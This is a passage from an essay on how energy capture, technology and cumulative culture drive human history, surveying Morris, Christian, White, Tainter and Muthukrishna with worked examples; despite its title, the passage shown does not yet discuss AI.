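# Energy, technology and cumulative culture as drivers of human history, and their use in forecasting AI

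## What these theories try to explain, and the terms they use

Several theories try to explain why human societies have become so much larger, richer and more complex since the last ice age. Around ten thousand years ago, people lived in bands and villages and belonged to communities of hundreds or at most a few thousand. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris (2022) estimates in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* that by 1 BCE the Roman and Han Chinese empires each ruled at least 60 million people. The largest states now have hundreds of millions of people, and two have over a billion.

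The timing was different for output. The economist Robert Lucas held that no society had experienced sustained growth before 1750 or 1800. Morris quotes Lucas and thinks he badly underrates the earlier period, but agrees that growth has been far faster in the last two centuries than ever before.

They disagree partly over what "growth" refers to. Total output is the number of people multiplied by output per person, and population can rise for millennia while output per person hardly changes. This happens whenever extra food leads to extra children, who then eat the surplus, a mechanism that economists call Malthusian after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. The economic historian Gregory Clark has extended it to the whole of the past and concluded that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. Morris replies that Malthus meant his argument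 for food and expressly exempted manufactured goods. Morris estimates from excavated houses that people's material possessions roughly tripled in the four to six thousand years before 1500 CE. Yet even on his own figures, living standards grew far less than the size of societies. Average incomes probably rose by less than half between 1000 BCE and 175 CE and then slipped back, while the population of the largest states grew thirtyfold between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE. So there are two facts to explain, a long increase in the size of societies and a late, steep increase in output per person, and a theory might explain only one of them.

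### Energy and the three eras

Money is a poor measure for comparing a forager with a factory worker, so many writers in this field count energy instead. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) defines energy capture as all the food, fuel and raw materials a person draws from the environment, including feed for animals. It is usually measured in kilocalories per person per day (the "calories" on food packets are kilocalories). Someone who eats much less than 2,000 a day for long will weaken and die early, and someone who eats much more than 3,000 will become obese, so the amount people eat directly can't grow much. Meat raises the total somewhat, since it takes about ten calories of feed to produce one of meat. Nearly all the rest of the long-run increase comes from fuel, buildings, clothes and tools.

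Readers used to electrical units may find watts easier. A watt is one joule per second, a kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds. The bare food requirement of 2,000 kilocalories a day is therefore 2,000 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400, or about 97 watts, which is what one old-fashioned light bulb draws. The average American in 2000 captured 230,000 kilocalories a day, 115 times the food requirement, which is about 11 kilowatts continuously.

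Human history falls into three broad eras according to the main way people obtain energy, and Morris named *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* after them. Foragers live on wild plants and animals. They must move with their food, which limits what they can own and how many can live together. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, Morris described forager societies as overwhelmingly, though not universally, egalitarian.

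Farming began with a change in the plants. Roughly one wild wheat or barley plant in a million has a mutation that keeps its ripe seeds on the stem. In the wild, such a plant leaves no offspring, but harvesters gather its seeds more often than others and sow them again, so the mutation spreads through the crop over many generations. Morris notes that archaeologists have found no domesticated seeds from before about 9000 BCE, but that Middle Eastern sites from 6000 BCE often contain only domesticated seeds. Domesticated cereals commonly yield twice as many calories as wild ones for the same labour. Over the following millennia, people in China, Mesoamerica, the Andes and several other regions independently domesticated their own plants. Farmers could settle, store food and accumulate wealth, and most of their societies became hierarchical.

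The third era opened in the eighteenth century, when British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

| Era | Approximate dates | Energy per person per day | As continuous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | until 9000 BCE | 4,000 to 5,500 kcal | 0.2 to 0.3 kW |
| Farming | 9000 BCE to 1800 CE | 5,500 to 38,000 kcal | 0.3 to 1.8 kW |
| Fossil fuels | since 1750–1800 | 38,000 to 230,000 kcal | 1.8 to 11 kW |

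The energy ranges are Morris's estimates for the most developed part of the West at each date, not world averages. That region moved from the Middle East and the Mediterranean to north-western Europe and then the United States. Many people still farmed or foraged long after the dates in the table. Morris roughly estimates that even where industry was most advanced, wood and other plant and animal materials still supplied slightly more energy than coal and oil in 1900. By these estimates, about 85 percent of the increase from 4,000 to 230,000 kilocalories came after 1800.

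### Exponential growth and the choice of chart

Whether that last figure means that little happened before 1800 depends partly on how one plots the data. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage each year. Its value after t years is Q(t) = Q₀e^(gt), where Q₀ is the starting amount and g is the growth rate. The quantity doubles in a fixed number of years, roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. On the figures above, energy capture grew by an average of about 0.014 percent a year between 14,000 BCE and 1800 CE, doubling about every 4,900 years. Between 1800 and 2000 it grew by about 0.9 percent a year, doubling every 77 years.

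On a linear chart, equal distances represent equal amounts. If the chart is ten centimetres tall and 230,000 kilocalories is at the top, the figure for foragers in 14,000 BCE is less than two millimetres above the base, and the figure for the British in 1800 is about a centimetre and a half higher. The line looks almost flat and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 4,000 to 8,000 is as tall as the step from 100,000 to 200,000. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln Q = ln Q₀ + gt, so steady growth appears as a straight line with slope g, and a bend in the line marks a change in the growth rate. On this chart, the nine-and-a-half-fold rise before 1800 takes up more than half the height, and the sixfold rise after it takes up the rest.

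Morris makes the same point with two linear charts of one set of estimates. The first, which he labels "Something happened", runs from 4000 BCE to around 1500 CE and shows an uneven but clear rise. The second, which he labels "Nothing happened", continues to 2000 CE, and the earlier rise is barely visible on it.

A logarithmic chart has its own bias, however, because it shows a doubling among foragers as the same size as a doubling among Americans, though the second involves far more coal, steel and smoke. A linear chart may be better for studying pollution or total output, but a logarithmic chart is the right one for studying rates of change. The long-run line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards because growth sped up over the millennia. Some economists fit it with a hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger.

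### Big history

Big history studies the human past as one story at the largest scale, usually together with the history of life and the universe. *Teaching & Researching Big History* (Grinin, Baker and colleagues, 2014) gives a working definition from the field's international association, which describes big history as the integrated history of the cosmos, the Earth, life and humanity.

The historian David Christian devised big history's best-known scheme, a series of eight "thresholds of increasing complexity". In *An Introduction to Big History*, the history educator Bob Bain describes a threshold as a moment when the right ingredients meet under the right conditions and form something new and more complex. For instance, the heat inside stars fuses simple atoms into heavier elements, from which planets can form. Christian's eight thresholds are the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier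 chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, our own species, agriculture, and the modern revolution with its fossil fuels. The last three begin the three eras in the table.

In Christian's view, collective learning carries humanity across those last thresholds. Many animals learn from one another, but later generations of chimpanzees lose most of what earlier ones discover. Human language lets people share so much information, so precisely, that a community gains knowledge faster than it forgets it. Knowledge therefore accumulates over generations, and some of it, such as writing or better ships, lets more people share what they know, which speeds up the process.

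Other big historians have found the thresholds arbitrary. Fred Spier, who helped found the field, argues in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History* (2022) that the scheme should be dropped. His main complaint is that nobody has stated what qualifies a change as a threshold. Agriculture counts, but the control of fire, plate tectonics and the move of life onto land do not, and Christian demotes the rise of states to a "mini threshold". The selection also heavily favours humans, since three of the eight thresholds fall within the last seven million years, about 0.05 percent of the age of the universe. Defenders told Spier privately that the selection was arbitrary but worked well in teaching. That is a fair reason to teach the thresholds, but not to treat them as evidence that history moves by steps of a certain kind.

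Spier's other objection, which matters more for a theory of history, is that a list of thresholds records only rises in complexity. He proposes "collective forgetting" as a companion to collective learning. The term could cover long declines. By Morris's estimates, the highest level of energy capture anywhere fell for about five centuries after 100 CE, and no society regained the Roman level until Song dynasty China around 1100. According to Bain, the geologist Walter Alvarez also departs from Christian, by giving a large role to accidents such as the impact 66 million years ago that killed the dinosaurs and made room for mammals. A theory that derives the course of history from one steady cause has to account for such accidents.

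### Cultural evolution, old and new

Christian's collective learning overlaps with the more technical idea of cultural evolution, which is change over time in what people learn from one another. Researchers study it much as biologists study species, by asking how new variants arise, how they pass from person to person and why some spread while others die out. Morris adopts the definition of culture given by the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, which is any information affecting behaviour that individuals acquire from others of their species by teaching, imitation or similar means. By this definition, chimpanzees have some culture. Those in one Tanzanian park fish for ants with long sticks, while those in a forest in Côte d'Ivoire use short ones. According to Richerson and Boyd, chimpanzees lack cumulative culture, which is knowledge that improves over generations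 beyond anything one individual could have invented.

Cultural evolution resembles biological evolution only loosely. Genetic mutations are random, whereas people usually try new things on purpose. Genes pass only from parent to child, but people can copy a neighbour or a foreigner, so cultural change can be much quicker. Selection among cultures can act on groups as well as individuals. But neither process has a goal. Morris points out that if a simpler way of life that uses less energy suits a place better, those who adopt it will flourish at the expense of those who do not.

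The modern theory differs from its Victorian namesake on this last point. In the 1870s the anthropologists Edward Tylor and Lewis Henry Morgan arranged the world's peoples on a ladder from savagery through barbarism to civilisation. They treated each rung as both a period in history and a rank, so they took living foragers to represent an early stage of their own society and, by implication, a lower one. But ranking living peoples does not show that any of them once lived as the others do now, so Tylor and Morgan were assuming the sequence they meant to establish. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, the ancient historian Walter Scheidel (2026) notes that anthropologists largely lost interest in searching for such universal laws. He thinks this was partly for the best, given the search's ties to "scientific" racism, but that the discipline rejected too much. Large-scale comparison was abandoned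 along with the ladder, and big history is still a fringe pursuit among historians, many of whom doubt that societies with different pasts can be usefully compared.

Those who compare societies now generally don't treat larger or more complex ones as better. According to the encyclopedia article *Culture and Energy Usage*, no one has seriously argued in more than fifty years that an evolutionary "advance" is in itself a change for the better. Morris makes the same point about social development, his term for a society's ability to get things done in the world. Modern Japan has more of it than medieval Japan did, but its people are not necessarily wiser or happier.

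### Measures and causes

Three explanations for why societies grow larger and more complex recur in this literature. According to the energy theory, they grow because they find ways to capture more energy. According to the knowledge theory, the cause is the stock of skills and ideas that people learn from one another and improve. According to the competition theory, rivalry between societies, above all in war, eliminates those whose customs and institutions cannot hold a large population together.

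All of these theories predict that energy use, technical knowledge and the size of states will rise together, so finding that they do is little help in choosing between them. Energy capture may be an excellent measure of social change without causing it. Suppose an irrigated valley produces more grain and comes under a king. The extra grain may have paid for the king's officials. Knowledge of how to dig canals may have made both the grain and the king's rule possible. Or the valley's villages may have united against an enemy first and dug the canals afterwards. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which change came first, or find places where one factor changed and the others did not.

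A cause can also limit or influence an outcome without determining it. The sociologist Fred Cottrell, whose work *Culture and Energy Usage* summarises, wrote in 1955 that the energy available to man "limits what he can do and influences what he ...". A limit rules out some kinds of society but leaves open which of the others will appear. *Culture and Energy Usage* gives an example from the 1970s, when Ireland and New Zealand burned similar amounts of fossil fuel per head, although observers commonly described Ireland as stagnant and New Zealand as a smooth-running success.

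Morris takes this weaker kind of position. He told Wiblin and Harris that energy correlates very strongly with the values people hold, but that the causal explanation is still very much open to argument. He also denied that energy flows determine what kind of society people have. In his view, they make some choices work out better than others, and people who choose badly do worse. His 2022 paper goes further and calls rising energy flows the most obvious side effect of cumulative cultural evolution, which would make accumulated knowledge the cause and energy the measure.

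## Energy as the driver of cultural evolution: White, Tainter and Muthukrishna

The American anthropologist Leslie White held the opposite view, that energy is the cause. He taught at the University of Michigan when most of his American colleagues had rejected theories of cultural evolution. In *The Science of Culture* (1949), White wrote that it is "energy that, at bottom, carries the culture process onward and upward" (quoted at length in Freitas's *Xenology*, 1979). Two later writers have reworked the claim. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies usually become more complex first, to solve problems, and then have to find the energy to sustain that complexity. Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist, keeps energy at the base of his theory but adds laws of innovation, cooperation and evolution to explain how people obtain more of it.

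### White's law

White published his law of cultural evolution in 1943 and restated it in later books. In the 1949 wording, culture evolves as people harness more energy per person per year, or as their tools use it more efficiently, if other factors stay constant. *Historical trends in global energy consumption* traces both parts of the law to the 1943 paper. It also cites the geologist Earl Cook, who noted in 1976 that the energy available to people, the forms of their societies and the size of their communities have been fairly closely correlated throughout history. White had made the stronger claim that changes in energy use cause culture to evolve.

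As an equation, the law is

P = E × T

where E is the energy a person harnesses in a year, T is the efficiency of the tools that put it to work, and P is the resulting output of goods and services per person. Wikipedia's *White's law* gives the more familiar version, C = ET, in which C is the degree of cultural development. Output and cultural development are not obviously the same thing, and much of the argument about the law turns on whether one can stand in for the other.

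Suppose an ox turning a village flour mill delivers 2,500 kilocalories of work a day, and the mill grinds 20 grams of flour for each kilocalorie. The village gets 2,500 × 20 = 50,000 grams, or 50 kilograms, a day. If the villagers harness a second ox, which they also have to feed, E doubles and they get 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 grams. If they instead keep one ox but fit better gears and sharper millstones, so that each kilocalorie grinds 40 grams, T doubles and they also get 2,500 × 40 = 100,000 grams.

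White called energy primary and tools merely the means that serve it, arguing that more energy leads people to improve their tools. A physical limit also supports his view, since no mill can do more work than the ox puts into it. Better design can at most double the output of a mill that already uses half the ox's effort, whereas the villagers can keep adding oxen as long as they have grass. But new sources of energy usually depend on new knowledge. A villager who works out how to build a watermill raises E without making the ox mill more efficient. E therefore depends on what people know, and White's formula has no separate term for knowledge.

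White saw history as a series of increases in E. In Wikipedia's summary of his scheme, people first used only their own muscles, then energy from domesticated animals, then from cultivated plants, then from coal, oil and gas, and finally nuclear energy. White's *Evolution of Culture* (1959) applied the theory in detail to the period up to the fall of Rome.

He also divided every culture into three layers. The lowest, technology, consists of the tools and techniques people use to get food, build shelter and defend themselves. The middle layer consists of the relations among people, which White described as their organised effort to use those tools. The top layer contains philosophy, belief and art. White thought that technology determines the form of the social system, and that the two together determine the content of people's ideas. Herding, farming and industrial technologies would each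 produce a matching philosophy, with one technology leading to totemism and another to astrology or quantum mechanics.

White accepted that influence also runs downwards, since laws affect how people use machines and beliefs affect laws. But he wrote that "to condition is one thing; to determine, quite another". The distinction is hard to apply. If a religious ban on pork changes which animals a people keep, belief has changed part of their technology, and White gave no rule for deciding when such an effect is large enough to count as determining.

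According to *Culture and Energy Usage*, White held that environmental change, population pressure and contact between cultures alter technology, which then alters the rest of culture. Energy is therefore not the first cause in his account either. He did not think that people could reshape their culture, individually or collectively, by choosing to vary how much energy they harness. On this reading, other pressures affect society through technology, and White's law describes the later part of that process.

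### Energy flows from stars to societies

Physical scientists had proposed similar ideas before White. In 1907 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald largely equated the growth and complexity of society with progress. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical biology, proposed an account of natural selection based on energy, now known as the maximum power principle. Organisms compete for available energy, so selection favours those that capture more of it and use it to survive and reproduce. Because power is energy per unit of time, a fast but wasteful organism can displace a slower, more efficient one while energy is plentiful.

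The ecologist Howard Odum extended the principle to any system that organises itself, including human societies. This gives White's theory an explanation it lacked for why high-energy societies should spread at the expense of others. But Odum did not conclude that more energy is always better. *Culture and Energy Usage* reports that he compared energy use in industrial countries to a cancer running out of control, and wanted feedback to restrain it. He wanted the world economy to regulate its fuel intake on the model of the American hunting licence. Hunters' fees pay for the care of game animals, and officials allow more hunting when the herds grow and less when they shrink.

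White started from physics too. He opened his chapter "Energy and Tools" with the claim that one can describe everything in the universe, from galaxies to societies of ants or men, in terms of energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has since tried to put numbers to that idea. His measure, energy rate density, is the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass:

Φₘ = energy flow ÷ mass

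He expresses it in ergs per second per gram (ten million ergs make a joule). In the table below, the ranges for stars and galaxies and for plants and animals come from Chaisson (2014). The Sun's value is its known output divided by its mass. The values in the last three rows are Morris's energy figures, given earlier, divided by a body weight of 70 kilograms.

| System | Ergs per second per gram |
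|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.01 to 100 |
| The Sun | 2 |
| Plants and animals | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| A person living on 2,000 kcal a day | 14,000 |
| Foragers capturing 4,000 kcal a day | 28,000 |
| Americans in 2000 | 1,600,000 |

Gram for gram, a human body processes energy about seven thousand times as fast as the Sun, whose huge output is spread over a huge mass. Chaisson observes that the rate per gram rises from physical systems to living things to societies and their machines, the order in which they appeared, and he treats this rise as a measure of growing complexity.

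One objection is that energy flow per gram does not measure complexity. Small animals use more energy for their weight than large ones, so a gram of mouse uses several times as much as a gram of human, yet nobody thinks the mouse is more complex. A candle flame also scores high. The figure for societies also depends on which mass is counted. Dividing by the mass of human bodies leaves out the steel, concrete and asphalt through which most of the energy flows, and including them would make the modern figure much lower.

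Chaisson can answer that he is comparing broad classes of things, whose values differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, and that energy makes complexity possible without being identical to it. This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a description of cosmic history, but it also means that the measure is of little use for comparing one farming society with another, which a theory of human history has to do. The essay *How Big History Works* makes the more modest claim that energy sets limits but leaves ample room for chance.

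### Whether the law is true by definition

Careless definitions can make White's equation impossible to refute. If T means output (P) per unit of energy (E), then E × T = E × P/E = P, whatever happened in history. The same is true with C in place of P if output is the only measure of cultural development.

Testing White's law requires a measure of development that does not already include energy or output, such as the size of the largest settlement, the number of levels of government or the number of specialised trades. The law could then fail if a people captured more energy per head while their government stayed the same. It could also fail if a society developed without capturing more energy per head, and here the evidence is awkward for White. *Animal and Human Energy* sets out a working hypothesis, common among anthropologists, that more efficient tools let populations grow larger and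 denser, and that crowding then forces people to find new ways of organising themselves. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not require any rise in energy per head, which is the E in White's law. If a better plough feeds twice as many people at the old standard of living, a village can grow into a town while E stays the same.

Morris's estimates support the same conclusion. The thirtyfold growth of the largest states before 1350 CE far exceeded the growth in energy capture per person, which rose only about sevenfold in the most developed part of the West during the whole farming era. A defender of White could use total energy instead, which grew much faster because population rose. But population would then be part of both measures, so some of the correlation would again come from the definitions.

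This criticism applies less to White's theory of layers than to his equation. His claim that technology determines social organisation, and that social organisation determines belief, is a factual one that could be wrong.

### Similar energy, different societies

In *Theory of Culture Change*, the anthropologist Julian Steward called his approach multilinear evolution. He held that the same causes produce the same results in some societies that had no contact with each other, but not necessarily in all societies. For example, he looked for a shared sequence of development among irrigation civilisations, where people in dry river valleys came to depend on canals, but he did not expect herders or forest farmers to follow it. He distinguished his approach from those of Morgan, Tylor and White because they looked for universal stages, while he looked for the causes of particular changes.

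Mesoamerica illustrates the difficulty with White's stages. Its peoples built cities and states on maize, with very few domesticated animals and none that could pull a plough, so they reached his third stage while largely missing his second.

White answered that his law concerned the culture of humankind as a whole and made no prediction about any one people. In his *Review of Leslie White*, Steward complained that this method deduces local history from universal principles, whereas most evolutionists of the time began with particular cultures and generalised from them. In 1960 the anthropologists Marshall Sahlins and Elman Service tried to reconcile the two views. They suggested that White was studying general evolution, the overall rise in energy and complexity, while Steward was studying specific evolution, the adaptation of each society to its surroundings. The anthropologist Richard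 Adams, who considered himself an intellectual descendant of White, later similarly treated only global processes as determined.

The truce made it harder for White's side to test its theory. There is only one human culture as a whole, so nobody can compare it with another that harnessed less energy. Researchers can only follow it through time, and energy, knowledge and the size of states have mostly risen together.

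Comparisons between societies suggest that energy sets only wide limits on culture. *Culture and Energy Usage* describes three farming peoples of precolonial Africa, the Bemba, the Tonga and the Chokwe, who all increased the energy available to them by acquiring slaves. The Bemba mainly traded them, the Tonga put them to work around the homestead, and the Chokwe used them as porters and traded them. In more recent cases, beliefs and politics helped to select the energy system, whereas White mainly argued that technology shapes beliefs and politics. Denmark chose not to build nuclear power stations and turned to wind, and in 1999 individuals and cooperatives owned 80 percent of its windmills. France and Japan expanded nuclear power between 1987 and 1997. White could still point out that all three countries have cities, factories, schools and salaried officials, and that no forager society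 has any of them.

The stirrup is a more direct challenge to the energy theory. *Culture and Energy Usage* repeats an argument, published by the historian Lynn White in 1962, that stirrups brought about European feudalism. A rider braced in stirrups could put the force of a galloping horse behind a spear without falling off. Mounted warfare then became decisive and too expensive for ordinary farmers, so land and power passed to a class of knights. The horses were no stronger than before, but riders could concentrate and release the horses' energy more precisely. If the argument is right, it supports a technological theory of society but not one based on the amount of energy. Many historians doubt it, partly because Chinese and steppe horsemen also used stirrups without developing the same institutions.

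In 1978, Laura Nader and Stephen Beckerman raised the separate question of whether more energy makes life better. *Culture and Energy Usage* reports, from their work, a popular view that Americans' lives improved as their energy use rose between 1935 and 1955, then got worse as it kept rising between 1955 and 1975. Nader and Beckerman took neither correlation as the true relationship, and concluded that an increase in energy use cannot by itself force a rise in the quality of life. Their conclusion counts against any policy that treats energy per head as a proxy for welfare, but it does not refute White, who never said that cultural development makes people happier.

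The energy historian Vaclav Smil accepts more of White's theory than these critics do. In a passage in Nat Eliason's notes on *Energy and Civilization*, Smil describes both prehistory and history as a quest to control larger, more concentrated and more versatile flows of energy. He calls this a biophysical perspective, and later in the book he sets out the limits of such explanations. Great art, for instance, shows no correlation with the energy its makers consumed. Similarly, Russia in 1995 ran on much the same coal mines, gas fields and power stations as it had in 1985, but the one-party state and the planned economy had gone. The new system still had to govern an industrial society, as a defender of White's layers could point out, but a theory that cannot distinguish the Soviet Union from its successor leaves out much of what historians want to explain.

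### Tainter: complexity first, energy afterwards

In White's theory, extra energy allows a society to become more complex. Tainter argues in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that the need for complexity usually comes first, and people then look for the energy to support it. By complexity he means having more kinds of parts, such as specialised jobs and institutions, and more organisation to hold them together. Societies become more complex to solve problems. A society threatened by raiders builds forts, and one whose farmers quarrel over water appoints officials to share it out. Each addition requires more energy, because soldiers and officials eat grain that they do not grow.

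Tainter's second claim is that the returns to complexity diminish. People tend to try the easy and effective solutions first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less. For example, a kingdom might build four forts, each of which takes 200 tonnes of grain a year to garrison. The first, on the main pass, saves 1,000 tonnes a year from raiders. The second saves another 500, the third 250 and the fourth 125. Every fort adds to the total saved, which reaches 1,875 tonnes, but the third leaves the kingdom only 50 tonnes better off and the fourth leaves it 75 tonnes worse off. In general, adding complexity is worthwhile only while the next step brings in more than it uses up. If B(C) is the benefit of having complexity C and K(C) is the amount of resources it takes, this condition is B′(C) > K′(C).

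A society beyond that point has little in reserve. It may collapse after a drought or invasion that it could once have survived, or its people may decide that the state is no longer worth supporting. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, and he thinks it can be a sensible way for those who live through it to save resources.

Rome is his best-known case. The early conquests more than paid for themselves. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing their own citizens' property. In energy terms, they were living on other peoples' stored harvests. Once the conquests slowed, the empire had to pay its army and officials out of each year's farming. Emperors covered emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, and the denarius fell from almost pure silver under Augustus to less than 5 percent silver by about 270 CE. Diocletian and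 his successors then enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. The empire survived the crisis, but it now cost more to run and had no new source of energy to meet that cost. The western half broke up in the fifth century.

This theory can explain decline, which White's law cannot easily do without an outside reason for E to fall. It also fits what is known about spare energy in small societies. The three African peoples mentioned above all had more energy than they spent. *Culture and Energy Usage* says that most members of any society have to work below full capacity most of the time to keep something in reserve for emergencies, and that people know of foods they ordinarily leave unharvested. If available energy were enough to produce organisation, these reserves should not stay unused. On Tainter's account, people leave them unused until a problem arises.

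The theory is hard to test, though. Historians can estimate what a legion cost but can hardly measure its benefits, so a claim that returns had fallen may rest mainly on the fact that the empire fell. Epidemics, civil wars and stronger neighbours could also explain Rome's collapse, and it isn't clear how much diminishing returns add to these explanations. A more general objection is that new inventions can raise the benefits of complexity at every level. Tainter has replied that research also has diminishing returns, and he and two colleagues found that American inventors were producing fewer patents per head as their teams grew. He accepts that a large new source of energy can support a great deal of complexity, but thinks it also allows societies to grow into new problems.

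Energy remains essential in this account, because a society can only keep using solutions it has the energy to sustain. White and Tainter may also each be right about different cases: White about colonists who find rich soil and build a town on the surplus, and Tainter about a state at war that extracts more grain from the soil it already has.

### Muthukrishna's four laws

In *A Theory of Everyone* (2023), Muthukrishna derives the history of life and human societies from four "laws of life". The law of energy is that living things need energy to do anything, so success depends on getting more of it. The law of innovation is that they find new ways to obtain energy and use it efficiently, and the law of cooperation is that they work together to do so. The law of evolution is that whatever fails to grow gets crowded out, so the arrangements that last are the ones that work, regardless of what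 anyone intended.

In human history the laws form a cycle. People discover a source of energy, such as cultivated plants, which gave farmers a regular and controlled supply of sunlight. The new source is worth more to a large group than to a small one, so cooperation spreads. A larger group contains more people who learn from one another, which speeds up innovation (the "collective brain"). Groups that exploit the source well then displace those that do not. Eventually growth uses up the surplus, and people have to share the available energy until somebody finds another source. Muthukrishna calls the limit set by available energy a ceiling and the minimum energy needed for a task an efficiency floor. What a society can do lies between the two. Insulation, for example, reduces the fuel needed to heat a house, but in practice never to zero, so efficiency cannot make up for a falling ceiling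 indefinitely.

Muthukrishna's most original argument concerns the law of cooperation. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Understanding Energy Is Essential to Understanding Ourselves*, he said that researchers usually ask whether people cooperate, when they should ask at what scale. A president who gives a contract to his son is cooperating with his family at the expense of his country. A manager who hires a friend is likewise cooperating with the friend at the expense of the company. He thinks this small-scale cooperation is stable and natural, and that the puzzle is how cooperation on a larger scale begins.

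Muthukrishna and his colleagues modelled large-scale cooperation as a stag hunt, a standard game in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone or join others to catch a stag. Suppose a rabbit gives 2 units of energy, and a stag gives 50 but takes five hunters. Each hunter in the party gets 10 units, so they do better together than alone. If the stags are so thin and scarce that an average hunt brings in only 5 units, each hunter gets 1 and does better with rabbits. In general, if a group of n people can obtain Y(n) units of energy, its members gain by expanding to m people only if Y(m)/m is greater than Y(n)/n. Muthukrishna said that capturing more energy was almost the only thing in the models that moved people from one scale of cooperation to the next.

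The game itself gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Even when stags are fat, a hunter who expects the others to stay at home should go after rabbits, because he cannot catch a stag alone. Everyone may then hunt rabbits indefinitely. A promise that people trust, or a chief who punishes absentees, would get them hunting stags even if the stags were no fatter. Institutions can therefore produce some of the cooperation that Muthukrishna attributes to energy. He recognises this problem, and told Behavioral Scientist that the Democratic Republic of the Congo has plenty of energy but that a small elite and its foreign partners take the benefit. He calls abundant energy a prerequisite for large-scale cooperation, meaning it is necessary but may not be enough.

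### Energy return and the claim that scarcity breeds conflict

Muthukrishna thinks the ceiling is now falling. His evidence is energy return on investment, the energy obtained from a source divided by the energy spent to obtain it. This ratio is based on net energy, which Mother Earth News explains as what remains after subtracting the energy used to get and concentrate a fuel. Society gains nothing if it spends ten units of energy to deliver ten. With a return of R, the share of the energy obtained that is left over is 1 − 1/R. Muthukrishna gives figures for how many barrels of oil people could find using the energy from one barrel at three dates.

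| Year | Barrels found per barrel spent | Share left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1950 | 100 | 99% |
| 2010 | 5 | 80% |

The return in the middle column fell by a factor of two hundred, but the share left over, in the right-hand column, fell much less. To have 100 barrels left over, an oil company had to find slightly more than 100 in 1919 and 125 in 2010. If the trend continued, it would matter a great deal, because the share then drops quickly, to 50 percent at a return of two and to nothing at a return of one. But the figures cover only the search for oil, not the energy used in pumping, refining and transport, and they don't show the return on coal, sunlight or uranium. The world also produced far more oil in 2010 than in 1919, so it had much more left to use even though finding it used a larger share.

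Muthukrishna predicts that the falling energy return will lead to more conflict. When energy is abundant, people gain more by cooperating than by fighting over shares. When it is scarce, one person's gain is another's loss, and people fall back on their own group. He compares this to a car park, where losing a space to another driver hardly matters if there are plenty left but is infuriating after half an hour of searching. For the same reason, he rejects proposals to shrink the economy to protect the climate, and favours nuclear power now and fusion later. In *A Theory of Everyone*, a review of the book for the London School of Economics, Sewry (2024) reports that Muthukrishna also attributes stagnant living standards, populism and international insecurity to energy scarcity.

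The twentieth century does not fit this prediction well. Both world wars took place in or near the period when oil yielded its highest returns, by Muthukrishna's figures. He could answer that abundance makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, and that old divisions take time to fade. He already needs that answer to explain the Congo case. But it makes the theory harder to test, because neither a war during abundance nor a delay of several decades before peace would count against it. In the interview, he supports the link between scarcity and conflict with models and analogies. A stronger case would need data on whether societies became more violent when their energy supply fell.

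Muthukrishna's account of the past also relies on linear charts. He told Behavioral Scientist that almost every measure of human progress, including the size of states, is flat until about the Industrial Revolution. On a logarithmic chart, however, the growth of ancient states is among the largest changes in the record.

Reviewers have mostly liked the book's ambition and doubted its completeness. Sewry praises its argument that humans owe their success more to social learning than to intelligence, but finds its policies, such as "start-up cities" and "programmable politics", too vague for the size of the crisis they are supposed to solve. He adds that Muthukrishna takes the virtues of capitalism and economic growth for granted, and that some readers would want a fuller treatment of climate change. Muthukrishna partly answers the objection about growth with his energy argument, because in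 his view people in a shrinking economy can gain only at one another's expense. Even if his policy proposals are weak, that does not show that the four laws are false.

Brian Padden's review in Religion & Liberty, *An Energetic Theory for the Future of Humanity*, criticizes the theory itself. Padden, a physics teacher, objects that Muthukrishna never tries to show that his four laws are necessary or sufficient and does not compare them with rival theories. He also thinks Muthukrishna makes energy too central. Energy may explain why people band together to hunt a stag, but showing that it governs literature or fashion would be a great feat. He points to monogamy as well, which the book calls an evolutionary mystery even though the custom is widespread. Muthukrishna could reply that energy can constrain everything people do, including writing poetry, without explaining each choice they make.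 That is a fair answer about literature, but it means giving up the claim to explain what people do within the constraint.

Padden's complaint about rival theories is harder to answer. A proper comparison would need places where energy became abundant but cooperation did not follow, such as the Congo, and places where cooperation spread without much new energy. Rome and Han China may come close to the latter, since both empires grew large while their economies still ran mainly on crops, wood and muscle.

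## Ian Morris's measurements of energy capture and social development

Nobody in Rome or Han China recorded how much energy people used, so comparisons between them rely on modern estimates. Morris compiled the fullest set to settle a dispute about why Western Europe and its former colonies came to dominate the world. He divides the existing answers into "long-term lock-in" and "short-term accident" theories. Lock-in theorists think that something in the distant past, such as climate or culture, gave the West a lasting advantage. Accident theorists think that East and West were much alike until about 1800, when lucky breaks gave the West access to fossil fuel energy. Morris thought the two camps were talking past each other because they looked at different periods and defined their terms differently. He hoped that, with a numerical index, they would have to say exactly where they disagreed.

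Morris uses "the West" to mean the societies descended from the first farmers around the headwaters of the Euphrates and Tigris, and "the East" to mean those descended from the first farmers between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. He scores only the most developed part, or core, of each. The Western core was in the central Mediterranean in 1 CE and eventually moved to the United States. The Eastern core stayed in China's great river valleys for most of the period and had moved to Japan by 1900. He leaves out the rest of the world because, by his reckoning, only East Asia has scored higher than the West since the ice age.

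### Four traits and a thousand points

The four parts of the index are energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. Morris measures organisation by the population of the largest city, since feeding and governing a big city takes a lot of organising. Information technology covers how many people can read, write and calculate, and what tools they have for storing and sending information. He wanted traits that left a record and did not depend on the observer's taste, which ruled out the quality of a society's art.

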